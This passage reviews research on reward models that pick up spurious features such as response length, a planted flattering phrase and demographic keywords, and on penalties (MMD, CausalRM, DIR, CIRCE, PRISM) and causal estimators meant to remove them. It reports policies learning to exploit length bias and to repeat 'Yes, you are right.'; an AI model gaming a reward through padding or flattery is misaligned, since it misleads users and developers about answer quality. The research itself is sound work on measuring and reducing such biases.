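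A randomized experiment that tests each answer at only one length wouldn't settle the question, because it would produce the same two halves. *Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives a continuous example with the same property. Changing one of its parameters changes the counterfactuals but doesn't affect any observational or interventional distribution.

The even split is the worst case, however. Fawkes and Evans' formula implies that if the same share p of long and short answers scores low, the probability of invariance is at least |1 − 2p|. When 90% of answers score low, length can matter for at most 20% of them. This bound is tight because the scores are lopsided, not because they are independent of length, and it doesn't carry over well to real rewards, which vary continuously. Long and short answers might have identical bell curves of reward, yet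 the best long answer might have been the worst if it had been short. Reversing the order in this way changes a typical reward by about twice the standard deviation. A narrower spread would make the change smaller, but the reward model would then hardly distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Fawkes and Evans also prove that among discrete causal models that satisfy the independences, the invariant ones have measure zero. In the example, exact invariance requires λ = ½, and a λ picked at random from the range has zero probability of being ½. A model that fails this requirement can still be nearly invariant. With λ = 0.499, the score would be unaffected for 99.8% of answers.

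### What length leaves unchanged in a text

They also prove that if all variables are discrete, then in almost all causal models an invariant function can use only variables that Z doesn't affect, directly or through others. So if Z affects every variable, the function must be constant.

Text is discrete, and length affects it. If the whole response counts as one variable, the theorem would seem to allow only a reward that gives every response the same score.

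Fawkes and Evans give one exception. Z adds either 0 or 2 to a number X, and a coin toss adds 0 or 1. Z affects X but not whether X is even. The content of an answer could be related to its text in the same way, since filler changes the text but not whether the answer names the right capital. "Almost all" excludes such cases because the theorem lets every probability in the model vary freely. If Z had any chance of adding 1 instead of 2, exact invariance would no longer hold.

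The filler case represents length fairly if "the same answer, but longer" means the original answer with filler appended by a fixed rule, which leaves the facts unchanged. But the phrase could also mean the answer that the same writer would have produced with a 400-word allowance. That answer could differ in its choice of facts, its tone and its number of mistakes, so little beyond the prompt is certain to stay the same. Under this second meaning the theorem is a serious warning, but only about exact invariance. A reward that changed noticeably for one response in a thousand would fail the definition, even though no developer would mind.

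The data are not enough to decide between these readings. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) explains why the second is not well defined for responses from a language model. A language model gives probabilities for the next word, and a random draw then picks one. To find out what the model would have written under a different setting with the same random draw, one has to specify how the draw determines the word. Different specifications can agree on every probability but produce different counterfactual texts. Ravfogel and colleagues chose one partly because it has long been used in research on human choice. Using it, they found that supposedly narrow changes to a model, such as altering how it handles gender, also changed unrelated parts of its output.

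### How likely exact cancellation is

Fairness researchers have already argued over the gap between independence and invariance. If Z is a person's race or sex, counterfactual invariance becomes counterfactual fairness, and overall independence becomes demographic parity, the requirement that predictions have the same distribution in every group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two are nearly equivalent, since a trivial modification makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that for any predictor with demographic parity, an adversary can choose a world that explains the data but makes the predictor unfair. The four types of answer above support Silva's reply, because an adversary could set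 λ to 0.

A better defence of independence is to argue that such worlds are unlikely. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, assume faithfulness, meaning that no causal effects happen to cancel out exactly. Independence and invariance are then equivalent under suitable causal graphs. For instance, when an outside process affects the label but not the true quality, a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if it has demographic parity. The exclusive-or violates faithfulness because the effect of Z when U is 0 exactly cancels its effect when U is 1.

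This is a reasonable assumption for processes that nobody has tuned. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives a linguistic example. In "the pizza was great", changing "was" to "wasn't" reverses the sentiment, and so does changing "great" to "disappointing". Neither word predicts the sentiment on its own if exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews use negation. So text can have an exclusive-or structure, but the individual words are uninformative only when this balance is exact, and Eisenstein notes that the number of balances required grows with the size of the grammar.

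Faithfulness is least plausible for a reward model trained with an independence penalty, because the penalty pushes the model towards balance. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (Pogodin, Deka and colleagues, 2022) proves that its penalty is zero exactly when the conditional independence holds, so driving it to zero guarantees that independence and nothing more. In the example with how-to and factual questions, the reward model that ignores length and the one that adds and subtracts 0.2 both satisfy overall independence. The second predicts the annotators' choices better, so the ordinary training loss favors it.

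*Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, by Quinzan and colleagues, seems to contradict all this. It presents a conditional independence that is sufficient for invariance, and describes any predictor that satisfies it as "provably counterfactually invariant". The disagreement is mostly about the definition of invariance. Fawkes and Evans prove that independence given a valid adjustment set is equivalent to *distributional* invariance given that set. This independence doesn't guarantee strict invariance. If the comparison also holds fixed a variable that Z affects and that affects the outcome, it doesn't guarantee distributional invariance either.

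### What the necessary condition is worth

Wang and colleagues call independence "merely a necessary condition" and use it to narrow down the candidates. It rules out the simplest fault. If content is unrelated to length, a reward model that adds 0.41 to every long answer gives long answers a higher average reward, which a penalty on dependence will detect. A length effect that is positive for some responses and negative for others can remain despite the penalty.

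An effect that averages out across question types can still do harm, because best-of-n selection would amplify it within each type. Applying the penalty separately to each type would catch this, but only if someone thought to record the type. Even then, the penalty could miss an effect that raised the reward of long correct answers and lowered that of long incorrect ones.

Veitch and colleagues tested whether independence brings invariance in practice. They attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words in product reviews, so that "the" might become "thexxxxx", and made the suffix correlate with the star rating. After training, they swapped the suffixes and measured how often the predicted rating switched between good and bad. With the penalty that matched the causal graph, the rate fell to 1.4%, and the best result with the mismatched penalty was 2.8%. Enforcing independence nearly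 produced invariance in this test, but the case was favorable because a network is unlikely to learn that a meaningless suffix raises the rating of some reviews and lowers that of others, and it is much more likely to learn such mixed effects for length.

### Asking the reward model directly

The suffix swap suggests a way to avoid much of the problem. An annotator can't judge both versions of a response in exactly the same circumstances, but a developer can run a reward model on both and compare the rewards. Silva's adversary can dispute whether the second text is the right counterfactual, but not what reward it gets. For the how-to and factual questions, a few dozen answers, each written at two lengths, would be enough to reveal the changes of 0.4.

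The developer would have to look at the individual changes, since their average is zero. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to rewrite responses and estimates the average effect of an attribute on the reward. An average effect of zero would not establish invariance. The rewrites also alter attributes they should leave unchanged. RATE corrects for this by letting the errors cancel over many responses, so it can't be used to verify the change in reward for any single response.

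*reWordBench* (2025) directly tests existing reward models by transforming their inputs in ways that preserve the meaning, or at least the correct ranking of the two responses. Leading models lost a good deal of accuracy even after minor changes, and sometimes fell significantly below chance. In one case, changing a few words reversed the preference of a model that ranked among the best on a standard benchmark. The researchers then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. This roughly halved the loss of accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons and also helped against other kinds of transformation. Training on edited pairs directly enforces the equality in the definition for those edits, and needs no assumption about cancellation.

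The difficulty is now in writing the counterfactual text rather than in obtaining its reward. Wang and colleagues say they use independence because good counterfactuals are scarce. It is very hard to turn a response of length 100 into the response of length 50 that would have taken its place. A paraphrase is easier to produce, but it is of little use for testing the effect of length.

An editor can also make good edits and still miss some counterfactuals. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, imagine product reviews in which 90% of the reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic. A review with a positive tone probably comes from a straightforward reviewer who liked the product, so an editor asked to reverse the sentiment writes a negative version. But the review may have come from a sarcastic reviewer who disliked the product, and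 who would have written in a neutral tone after liking it. Counterfactual invariance requires the same prediction for the positive, negative and neutral versions, while training on the editor's best guess covers only the positive and negative ones. Mouli and colleagues prove that invariance to the most likely edit is in general weaker than counterfactual invariance.

Their solution is to make a separate edit for each likely interpretation. An answer may be long because the writer padded it or because the writer was thorough, so an editor would have to write one short version without the filler and another without some of the steps. A designer who wants the reward to stay the same when filler is removed may still want it to change when steps are removed.

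## Kernel penalties on designated spurious variables

Rewriting a response at another length is hard, so many methods instead penalize the reward model if its rewards depend on length. A developer then only needs to know each response's length. Wang and colleagues build their penalty from the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two distributions are, such as the rewards of short responses and the rewards of long ones.

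### The distance between two sets of rewards

MMD relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two values are. The Gaussian kernel k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2) equals 1 when a and b are the same and approaches 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD compares similarity within each group to similarity across groups:

MMD² = average k within group 1 + average k within group 2 − 2 · average k across the groups.

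Suppose two short responses both have a reward of 0 and two long ones both have a reward of 1. The average similarity is 1 within each group and exp(−½) ≈ 0.607 across the groups, so MMD² ≈ 1 + 1 − 2 · 0.607 ≈ 0.79. If each group had one reward of 0 and one of 1, the three averages would be equal and MMD² would be 0.

MMD also detects differences that comparing averages would miss. The rewards {−1, 1} and {0, 0} have the same average, but their MMD² is 0.35. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

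Wang and colleagues give an equivalent definition. Take a function of the reward, average it over each group, and square the difference. MMD² is the largest value this can reach for any function in a class that the kernel defines. (The class has to be bounded, or the difference could grow without limit.)

A realistic length bonus produces a small MMD. If long responses score 0.41 higher than short ones and rewards don't otherwise vary, MMD² is 0.16. If differences in content also give the rewards a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same bonus produces an MMD² of only 0.03.

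### Wang and colleagues' objective

The method starts from the usual Bradley–Terry loss. It sorts all the responses in a training batch into M bins by the spurious variable, computes the squared MMD between the rewards in every pair of bins, and adds the results to the loss:

loss = −average log σ(margin) + λ · Σ MMD²(rewards in bin m, rewards in bin m′).

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. A binary variable, such as whether a response contains a certain phrase, needs only two bins. For length, Wang and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 bins.

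More bins give a finer comparison but leave fewer responses in each. A batch of 128 pairs has 256 responses, so 30 bins would get eight or nine each. With normally distributed rewards and eight responses per bin, a simple estimate of MMD² averages about 0.11 even when length has no effect, well above the 0.03 that a real length bonus would add. This excess comes from comparing each response with itself, and it shrinks as the rewards move closer together, so penalizing the simple estimate also pushes the model to give every response a similar reward. An estimate that leaves out the self-comparisons avoids this bias but is still noisy.

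Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about what the penalty acts on. They first define it on the network's internal representation of the prompt and response, from which the last layer computes the reward, but in the full objective they apply it to the reward itself. Penalizing the representation is stricter. If the representation has the same distribution at every length, so does any reward computed from it, but the reward can have the same distribution at every length even when the representation does not.

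They also train two versions of the model. The unconditional version compares all responses in one bin with all those in another, while the conditional version makes the comparison separately among chosen responses and among rejected ones. The choice matters most when the spurious variable is closely tied to the label. Suppose a phrase appears in 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones, and a perfect reward model gives every chosen response a 1 and every rejected one a 0. Responses with the phrase have an average reward of 0.8, and the others average 0.2. The unconditional MMD² is 0.28, so training penalizes the reward model even though it ignores the phrase. The conditional penalty is zero, because chosen responses all score 1 and rejected ones all score 0, with or without the phrase.

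### What happened in the experiments

The flattery experiment used this 80/20 design. In each prompt, the user asks a question and suggests the correct answer, but says they aren't sure. Wang and colleagues planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in the responses, trained reward models on the pairs, and used those reward models to train policies based on Meta's Llama-3 8B. They then sampled 50 responses to each test prompt from each policy. The phrase appeared in all 50 responses for 92.67% of prompts with the standard reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional version and 19.78% with the conditional one.

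The two versions rank as the 80/20 calculation would suggest, but the size of the improvement is hard to judge because the paper describes the measure in two ways. If it counts prompts where all 50 responses contain the phrase, and every response has the same chance of containing it, a rate of 19.78% corresponds to a chance of about 97% per response, compared with 99.8% for the standard model. Even a policy that used the phrase at its training rate of 80% would produce it in all 50 responses for only about one prompt in 70,000. If the measure instead counts prompts where *any* of the 50 responses contains the phrase, the conditional policy would use it in fewer than 1% of its responses, and the penalty would have almost eliminated it. The user's suggestion is always correct in these prompts, so the experiment tests for a verbal habit and not for agreement with false beliefs.

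For length, Wang and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions with paired responses. They trained 60 policies, one for each combination of three bin counts, five values of λ and four strengths of the KL penalty. The baseline was a standard reward model with an explicit deduction for length, which they tuned over 56 settings. The comparison is fair because the baseline could also correct for length and received a similar amount of tuning. The policies trained with the MMD penalty generally did better against the starting model, but the paper shows this only in plots.

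They also ranked 50 responses per prompt with reward models trained at different values of λ. Models trained with a higher λ ranked shorter responses higher. This shows that the penalty reduced the preference for long responses, but a reward that favors short ones would not be invariant to length either.

The concept experiment used reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon. Wang and colleagues filtered the training data so that every positive review was linked to one concept, such as food. The prompt was a request for the sentiment of a review, with the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong one as the rejected response. The table averages their results over three concepts per dataset, giving equal weight to reviews with and without the concept. Bias is how strongly the model tends to predict a particular sentiment when the concept is present, and zero is best.

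| Dataset | Standard: accuracy / bias | Conditional: accuracy / bias | Unconditional: accuracy / bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.6% / 13.9 | 98.4% / 0.6 | 97.4% / 3.8 |
| IMDB | 74.1% / 18.2 | 59.1% / 6.2 | 87.9% / 11.7 |
| Amazon shoes | 63.2% / 9.9 | 83.3% / 1.8 | 61.8% / 2.3 |

The conditional version had the lower bias for eight of the nine concepts. On IMDB, though, its accuracy was not far above chance, and random guessing produces no bias. The Yelp gains are suspiciously large. Telling positive reviews from negative ones is easy for a model of this size, so a baseline below 70% may have had training problems besides the concept.

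It is also unclear how the unconditional penalty could have reduced this bias. The concept is in the review, which is part of the prompt, so both responses to a prompt fall into the same bin. For example, a reward model could give "positive" a 1 and "negative" a −1 whenever the review mentions food, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both bins would then contain equal numbers of 1s and −1s, so the unconditional MMD would be zero even though food is the only feature of the review that affects the reward. The conditional version would detect the problem if some negative reviews mention food, because their chosen response, "negative", would have an unusually low reward. A penalty on the representation could also detect it. The unconditional results may therefore come from training code that penalized the representation, or from some indirect effect of the penalty.

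The last experiment measured discrimination. Wang and colleagues selected 35,567 conversations from HH-RLHF that contain demographic keywords and sorted them into 60 bins by age, gender and race. Some of the keywords, such as "old" and "white", can also match text that isn't about people. They tested the trained policies on yes-or-no decisions about fictional people, such as whether someone should get priority for a kidney transplant, and estimated how much the answers depended on demographics. The average effect was 0.121 with the standard reward model, 0.084 with the conditional version and 0.058 with the unconditional one.

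Nearly all of the improvement came from questions in which a name was the only sign of race and gender. When race and gender were explicit, the average effect was 0.018 for the standard model and 0.009 for both penalized versions, but it was already 0.007 before any reinforcement learning. The results for single attributes are also mixed. When a name was the only sign of gender, the conditional version did worse than the standard model, at 0.264 against 0.181.

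### A test by a rival group

Yang and colleagues tested the MMD penalty as a baseline for their method, CausalRM. They measured how often reward models ranked pairs correctly on data like the training set and on other benchmarks. Their results also include ODIN, an earlier method that splits the reward into a length part and a quality part.

| Reward model | Mathematics: similar / other data | Dialogue with a planted phrase: similar / other data |
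|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% / 83.0% | 59.2% / 53.9% |
| ODIN | 68.8% / 83.2% | 66.7% / 57.5% |
| MMD penalty | 69.3% / 83.6% | 67.1% / 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% / 85.6% | 70.6% / 61.2% |

With length as the spurious variable, the MMD penalty improved accuracy on the mathematics problems by only about a point. It helped much more with the planted phrase, which had lowered the standard model's score by 11.4 points on dialogue similar to the training data. The model with the penalty scored 7.9 points above that lowered score. This is better evidence for the penalty than Wang and colleagues' flattery experiment, because the measure is clear and the testers had no stake in the penalty's success, although they did have a stake in CausalRM doing better.

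CausalRM doesn't require the developer to name a spurious variable. It divides the network's representation into causal and non-causal parts and computes the reward from the causal part alone. A second predictor tries to recover the annotators' preferences from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the representation to prevent this. With the planted phrase, CausalRM's accuracy on similar data fell by just 1.7 points. When Yang and colleagues grouped mathematics solutions by length, the average reward varied less between groups with CausalRM than with the MMD penalty (standard deviation 0.03 versus 0.09).

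It isn't obvious why this works. A planted phrase predicts the label, so the training objective favors removing it from the non-causal part and keeping it in the causal part. The main counter to this is a further penalty on how much information the causal part holds, which also penalizes useful information. Still, removing the second predictor reduced accuracy on the planted-phrase data by 3.3 points, so that predictor helps somewhat in practice.

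### Two prompts that defeat the penalty

A reward model can have an MMD of zero while length decides every comparison. Suppose one prompt has answers of 50 and 100 words, and another has answers of 400 and 450 words. If the reward is the number of words for the first prompt and the number of words minus 350 for the second, both prompts have rewards of 50 and 100, with the higher reward going to the longer answer.

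| Prompt | Answer length | Bin | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 words | Short | 50 |
| First | 100 words | Short | 100 |
| Second | 400 words | Long | 50 |
| Second | 450 words | Long | 100 |

Both bins contain the rewards 50 and 100, so their MMD is zero. Yet the longer answer to each prompt wins by a huge margin. If annotators chose the longer answer both times, the conditional version would also miss this preference for length, because both chosen answers score 100 and both rejected ones score 50.

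Each prompt's rewards have their own arbitrary constant, so training can lower the penalty by adjusting these constants, as the subtraction of 350 does, without changing any comparison. This weakness is separate from the problem of length effects that cancel out, since this example has the simplest kind of length bias, in which the effect is the same everywhere.

The penalty can also apply to a reward model that ignores length. Such a model might give higher rewards to all answers about proofs than to all answers about dates. Since answers about proofs are longer, the long bin would have higher rewards and the model would be penalized, even though length doesn't affect any comparison.

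Narrower bins help only partly. With separate bins for 50, 100, 400 and 450 words, the penalty would detect the difference between the 50-word and 100-word answers. But suppose there are 30 bins, and each prompt's two answers fall into neighboring bins, with a reward of 0 for the shorter and 1 for the longer. If the prompts are spread evenly across the bins, every bin except the first and last has equal numbers of 0s and 1s. The distribution of rewards is then identical in 28 of the 30 bins, even though the longer answer always gets the higher reward.

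Wang and colleagues also propose a version for direct preference optimization, which replaces the reward with the ratio of the policy's probability to the starting model's. This restricts the constants somewhat, because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt must add up to 1. The policy could still raise or lower the probabilities of both responses in a training pair together by moving probability to or from responses outside the dataset.

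### Penalties within prompts

The fix is to measure both reward and length relative to the prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average reward isn't enough, because the rewards in the example would become −25 and 25 for both prompts, and the short and long bins would still match. If the bins also separate the shorter answer to each prompt from the longer one, the shorter answers both have a reward of −25 and the longer ones both have 25, so the MMD is large.

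For a prompt with two responses, let m be the reward of the longer response minus the reward of the shorter one. In this version of the penalty, the MMD is zero exactly when the distribution of m is symmetric around zero, which means that the longer response wins as often as the shorter one, and by the same margins. A developer might not want this if longer responses are often better. The penalty would also miss length effects that cancel out across types of question.

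Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, also use relative attributes. Their method, DIR, trains a small classifier to predict an attribute of the pair, such as whether the chosen response is the longer one, from the reward model's representations of both responses. The penalty for each pair is

log q(its own attribute) − average of log q(the attribute of each pair in the batch),

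where q is the probability that the classifier assigns after reading that pair's representations. Suppose the chosen response is longer in half the pairs, and the classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 90% every time. The penalty is then ½ ln 9, or 1.10. If the classifier can't tell which response is longer, the penalty is zero. In each training step the classifier first gets better at the task, and the reward model then adjusts its representations to make the task harder.

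This removes the advantage of shifting all of a prompt's rewards together. But if the longer response won every pair, the attribute would never vary, and DIR's penalty would be zero regardless of what the reward model did. DIR therefore needs a reasonable number of pairs that the shorter response won. It also tries to remove all information about relative length from the representations, even information that the reward doesn't use.

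Both versions of Wang and colleagues' penalty compare rewards across bins of the spurious variable, and the conditional version makes this comparison separately for chosen and rejected responses. Neither version forces the rewards of chosen and rejected responses to match, which is Li and colleagues' criticism and would defeat the purpose of a reward model. The criticism is partly right about the unconditional version, since a penalty on a phrase that is much more common in chosen responses pushes the rewards of the two groups together.

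### Conditional independence in small batches

Comparing responses only with others to the same prompt tests for conditional independence, which is difficult to measure during training because a batch might contain only one pair per prompt, leaving almost nothing to compare.

Pogodin and colleagues developed CIRCE, a kernel penalty that encourages a network's representation to be independent of a spurious variable Z when a property Y is held fixed. Before training, they use separate data to fit a regression that predicts Z from Y. During training, the penalty measures how strongly the representation is related to the residual, the part of Z that Y didn't predict. Earlier kernel penalties also had to regress the changing representation on Y in every batch, which made them slower and noisier. CIRCE needs only the one regression because the conditional independence holds if no function of the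 representation correlates with the residual of any function of Z and Y.

For a batch of B examples, the penalty is

1/(B(B − 1)) · Σ k(representation i, representation j) · k(Yᵢ, Yⱼ) · (residual i · residual j),

where the sum runs over all i and j, and the residuals are for kernel features of Z rather than Z itself. These features allow CIRCE to detect relationships that aren't linear.

Pogodin and colleagues didn't apply CIRCE to reward models, but the two-prompt example shows how it could help. Let Y be the prompt and Z the length. The expected lengths are 75 and 425 words, so the residuals are −25 and 25 for both prompts. In the simplest linear version, the penalty depends on the average product of reward and residual, which is 625. Adding a constant c to both rewards for a prompt adds −25c and 25c to the products. These cancel, so changing the constants no longer removes the penalty.

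Predicting length from the prompt would be hard in practice, because CIRCE is designed for a Y with relatively few dimensions and a prompt is a text, which has many. A developer might instead use a rougher description of the prompt, such as the type of question, but differences between prompts of the same type would then affect the penalty again.

Pogodin and colleagues' experiments show that enforcing invariance can greatly reduce accuracy. In one synthetic test, CIRCE lowered the variation in predictions under changes to Z from 0.180 to almost zero, but the mean squared error rose from 0.0002 to 0.197. In another, the error rose from 0.027 to 1.168. They had scaled the data to a variance of 1, so the predictor in this second test was no better than always guessing the average. The two rival penalties had nearly the same errors, which suggests that the loss of accuracy came from the invariance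 requirement itself.

CIRCE's benefit was clearer in the image experiments. A network had to predict a shape's vertical position, which was correlated with its horizontal position in the training images but not in the test images. When the correlation was linear, CIRCE did about as well as the best competing method. When it was nonlinear, CIRCE had the lowest error on the test images, and a penalty that removes only linear relationships did poorly.

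### PRISM's two terms

The penalties so far mostly deal with one spurious variable at a time. Ye and colleagues designed PRISM to handle several at once. It measures length and vocabulary with simple rules, and asks GPT-4o to rate other attributes, including flattery and creativity, from 0 to 10. The training loss is

−average log σ(margin − λ₁K) + λ₂R.

The kernel K compares the attributes of the chosen and rejected responses. It is a weighted average of terms of the form exp(−(difference in attribute)²/ω²), where ω sets how quickly similarity falls off. K equals 1 when the two responses have identical attributes and approaches 0 when their attributes are very different.

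Because K is inside the logistic function, it changes the margin a pair needs to reach a given loss. Two responses with the same length and tone need a margin larger by λ₁, while two that differ greatly in these attributes need no increase. This makes pairs with similar attributes count for more in training, which is sensible because spurious attributes can't explain why one response won.

The effect is small, however, because λ₁ never goes above 0.1. The term increases a pair's influence on the network's updates by at most 5% when the margin is 0. K is also the same whichever response is longer, so it can't directly cancel a length bonus. The weights in the average are learned too, so training can lower the loss by putting more weight on the attributes that differ most between the two responses, which makes K smaller and weakens the term further.

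Ye and colleagues derive K from a theory of kernels that stay the same under certain transformations. They treat lengthening a response or changing its tone as such a transformation, so the kernel in the theory does not depend on response length. But the kernel in the training loss compares the lengths of the two responses directly, so the theory offers little support for the method as implemented.

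R, the more direct penalty, sums the squared correlations between each attribute and the reward across the batch. It measures only linear relationships, and it pools responses to different prompts. In the two-prompt example, the correlation between reward and length is 0.14, so its square is just 0.02. If the reward for the second prompt were the length minus 357 instead of 350, the correlation would almost disappear.

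One of the attributes that GPT-4o rates is helpfulness. A reward model should give helpful responses higher rewards, but R penalizes it for doing so. The damage is limited because λ₂ also stays at or below 0.1. A correlation of 0.5 between reward and helpfulness would add at most 0.025 to the loss, compared with 0.69 for a pair that the model can't tell apart. With a stronger penalty, PRISM would start to remove the quality that it is supposed to measure. (Errors in the ratings are a separate problem.)

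PRISM scored 87.8 on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs used to test reward models on chat, safety and reasoning. The next best model, GRM, scored 87.0, and a standard reward model of the same size from the project that assembled PRISM's training data scored 84.7. More than half of PRISM's gain over the standard model came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 93.1%. The gain on difficult chat pairs was 3.2 points. Ye and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with each term removed in turn, so it's hard to tell how much either term contributed.

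RM-Bench is a better test of spurious features because it includes both plainer and more elaborate answers. PRISM had the highest average of the 13 models compared, at 71.0% against 70.1% for the runner-up. On the hard items, where the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style, it ranked only 46.9% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Five other models did better on these items, the best reaching 53.0%. On the easy items, where style favors the correct answer, PRISM scored 90.6%.

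On the same benchmark, Ye and colleagues found that PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery, whereas a standard model's rewards correlated strongly with length. A reward that has no correlation with style across prompts can still vary with style within each prompt, as in the two-prompt example. The gap of nearly 44 points between easy and hard items suggests that PRISM's reward often does. Part of the gap may also come from formatting, such as headings and lists, which PRISM does not penalize.

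## Overlap, confounding and measurement error

A kernel penalty weakens any link between reward and length, including the part that exists because complete answers tend to be longer. To remove only the contribution of length itself, a developer needs to know how large that contribution is. Several studies borrow the methods medical researchers use to estimate how much of a patient's recovery a drug caused, and treat an attribute of a text as the drug.

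### Length as a treatment

Let W be 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one, and let Y(1) and Y(0) be the long and short versions of the same response. Reber and colleagues define the average treatment effect of an attribute on the reward as

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))],

where X is the prompt, R is the reward model and E is the average over all responses. Averaging only over the responses that are in fact long gives the effect on the treated, and averaging only over the short ones gives the effect on the untreated.

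These averages can differ widely. Suppose a reward model adds 0.8 for length on how-to questions and nothing on factual ones. Suppose also that the two kinds of question are equally common, and that 90% of how-to answers are long but only 10% of factual ones are. The average effect of length over all answers is then 0.4. Long answers gain an average of 0.72 from their length, because 90% of them answer how-to questions. A policy that padded the short answers would gain an average of 0.08, because only 10% of those answer how-to questions.

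The outcome can be an annotator's choice instead of a reward. The effect of length on annotators' choices measures the bias in the labels, and its effect on the reward measures the bias in the reward model. If annotators' choices imply a length bonus of 0.41 and the reward model adds 0.8, training has roughly doubled the bias.

The average outcome for long responses minus the average for short ones can be a badly wrong estimate of the effect of length. Suppose half the users of a chat product are experts, who approve of 70% of answers whatever their length, and half are laypeople, who approve of 40%. Because of what they ask, experts get long answers 80% of the time and laypeople 20% of the time. Users then approve of 64% of long answers and 46% of short ones, a difference of 18 points, even though length has no effect on anyone's verdict.

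Causal inference relies on three conditions to estimate an effect from data like these. Consistency means that the recorded verdict on a long answer is the one that making the answer long would have produced, so "long" must have a definite meaning, such as padded or thorough. Unconfoundedness means that among cases with the same recorded background, nothing else influences both length and verdict. Overlap means that every background occurs with both long and short answers. In the example, comparing experts with experts and laypeople with laypeople satisfies all three, and the 18 points disappear. Unconfoundedness would fail if nobody had recorded whether the asker was an expert or a layperson.

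### When the text determines the treatment

A developer rarely knows which features of a response to hold fixed. Topic, accuracy and tone might be linked to length and affect the verdict. The cautious choice is to hold the whole text fixed, but that also fixes the length. Given the text, the probability that a response is long is 0 or 1, so overlap fails for every response in the dataset.

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, argue that overlap only appears to fail, because the comparison doesn't need to hold the whole text fixed. For example, they consider how politeness affects whether a complaint gets a quick reply. They divide the text into a part that depends only on politeness (perhaps the word "please"), a part that depends only on other properties such as the topic (the facts of the dispute), and a part that depends on both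 (a compliment about the particular service). Only the facts and the compliment can confound the comparison. With those fixed, the writer could still have said "please" or not, so polite and rude texts can overlap.

Write A for the treatment, Y for the outcome, X_Z for the part that depends only on other properties, and X_AZ for the part that depends on both. Gui and Veitch estimate a controlled direct effect,

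CDE = E[ E(Y | X_AZ, X_Z, do(A = 1)) − E(Y | X_AZ, X_Z, do(A = 0)) ],

where "do" stands for an intervention and the outer average runs over the texts that received the treatment. It is the change in the outcome if the writer had been rude while the facts and the compliment stayed as they were in the polite text.

For length, this effect would include filler but exclude the extra steps a writer adds only when writing at length about a proof, because those steps depend on both length and topic. Designers who call padding spurious mean something close to this effect. Requiring only that the reward not depend on this effect is a weaker standard than counterfactual invariance, which also rules out dependence on the extra steps.

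Gui and Veitch prove that observational data identify this effect under three assumptions:

1. The causal structure is right. The reader perceives the treatment from the text, the perceived treatment and the two other parts of the text determine the outcome, and the text contains all common causes of the perceived treatment and the outcome.
2. Given those two parts, the probability of the treatment is strictly between 0 and 1.
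3. Readers perceive the treatment that the writer intended.

The third assumption is easy to accept for length, which anyone can see. It is harder to accept for flattery, because a reader may miss it or mistake a sincere compliment for it. The first assumption fails if a user's expertise influences both the answer's length and the verdict, unless the prompt and response together reveal that expertise.

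No one observes the parts of the text separately, so Gui and Veitch replace them with two predictions. Let Q₁ be the expected outcome for a text if readers perceive it as polite, and Q₀ the expected outcome if they perceive it as rude. Under the assumed causal structure, these two numbers are all the comparison has to hold fixed about the text. A polite text and a rude one can have the same Q₀ and Q₁ even though their wording always differs.

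The estimator has two stages. In the first, Gui and Veitch train DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict Q₁ and Q₀ with separate outputs. A third output predicts the treatment. They don't use its predictions, but training it discourages the network from throwing away information about confounders. The predictions for each text come from a model trained on other texts. The second stage estimates the propensity g, the probability that a text is polite given its pair of predictions, and combines everything in

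estimate = (1/n) Σ [ A(Y − Q₀)/p − (1 − A) · g/(p(1 − g)) · (Y − Q₀) ],

where p is the share of polite texts. The first term compares the outcomes of polite texts with what the network predicts for them had they been rude. The second term checks those predictions against real rude texts, with more weight on the ones that resemble polite texts. If Q₀ is 0.1 too low everywhere, the first term overstates the effect by 0.1, and the second finds the same 0.1 and subtracts it.

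With this check, the network's predictions don't need to be nearly as accurate. For n texts, their typical error has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), rather than faster than n^(−1/2) as it would without the check. With 10,000 texts, ignoring constants, that is an error of about 0.1 instead of 0.01.

The estimator still has a weakness because the output that predicts Q₀ is trained only on rude texts but applied to polite ones. The estimate is good only if this output ignores the polite wording, and nothing in the training loss ensures that it does.

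Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products. They counted a five-star rating as treatment and a one- or two-star rating as no treatment, and simulated the outcome so that they knew the true effect, which was either 1 or 0. The confounder was whether the product was a CD. In the noisier simulations, the average error was 0.50 to 0.56 for an estimator that used only the outcome predictions and at most 0.09 for the two-stage estimator. The simpler estimator was more accurate in one of the eight settings. The simpler estimator's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect at most 2% of the time, compared with 57% to 87% for the two-stage estimator, which is still below the intended 95%.

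Gui and Veitch also analysed real complaints to a US financial regulator. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a response within 15 days. After adjustment, they estimated that politeness made a timely response 20 points more likely, with an interval of 17 to 23 points. They say this matches intuition, but nobody knows the true effect, and the simulations suggest the interval is too narrow. The reversal does show that a raw comparison can tell a developer little about the effect of length.

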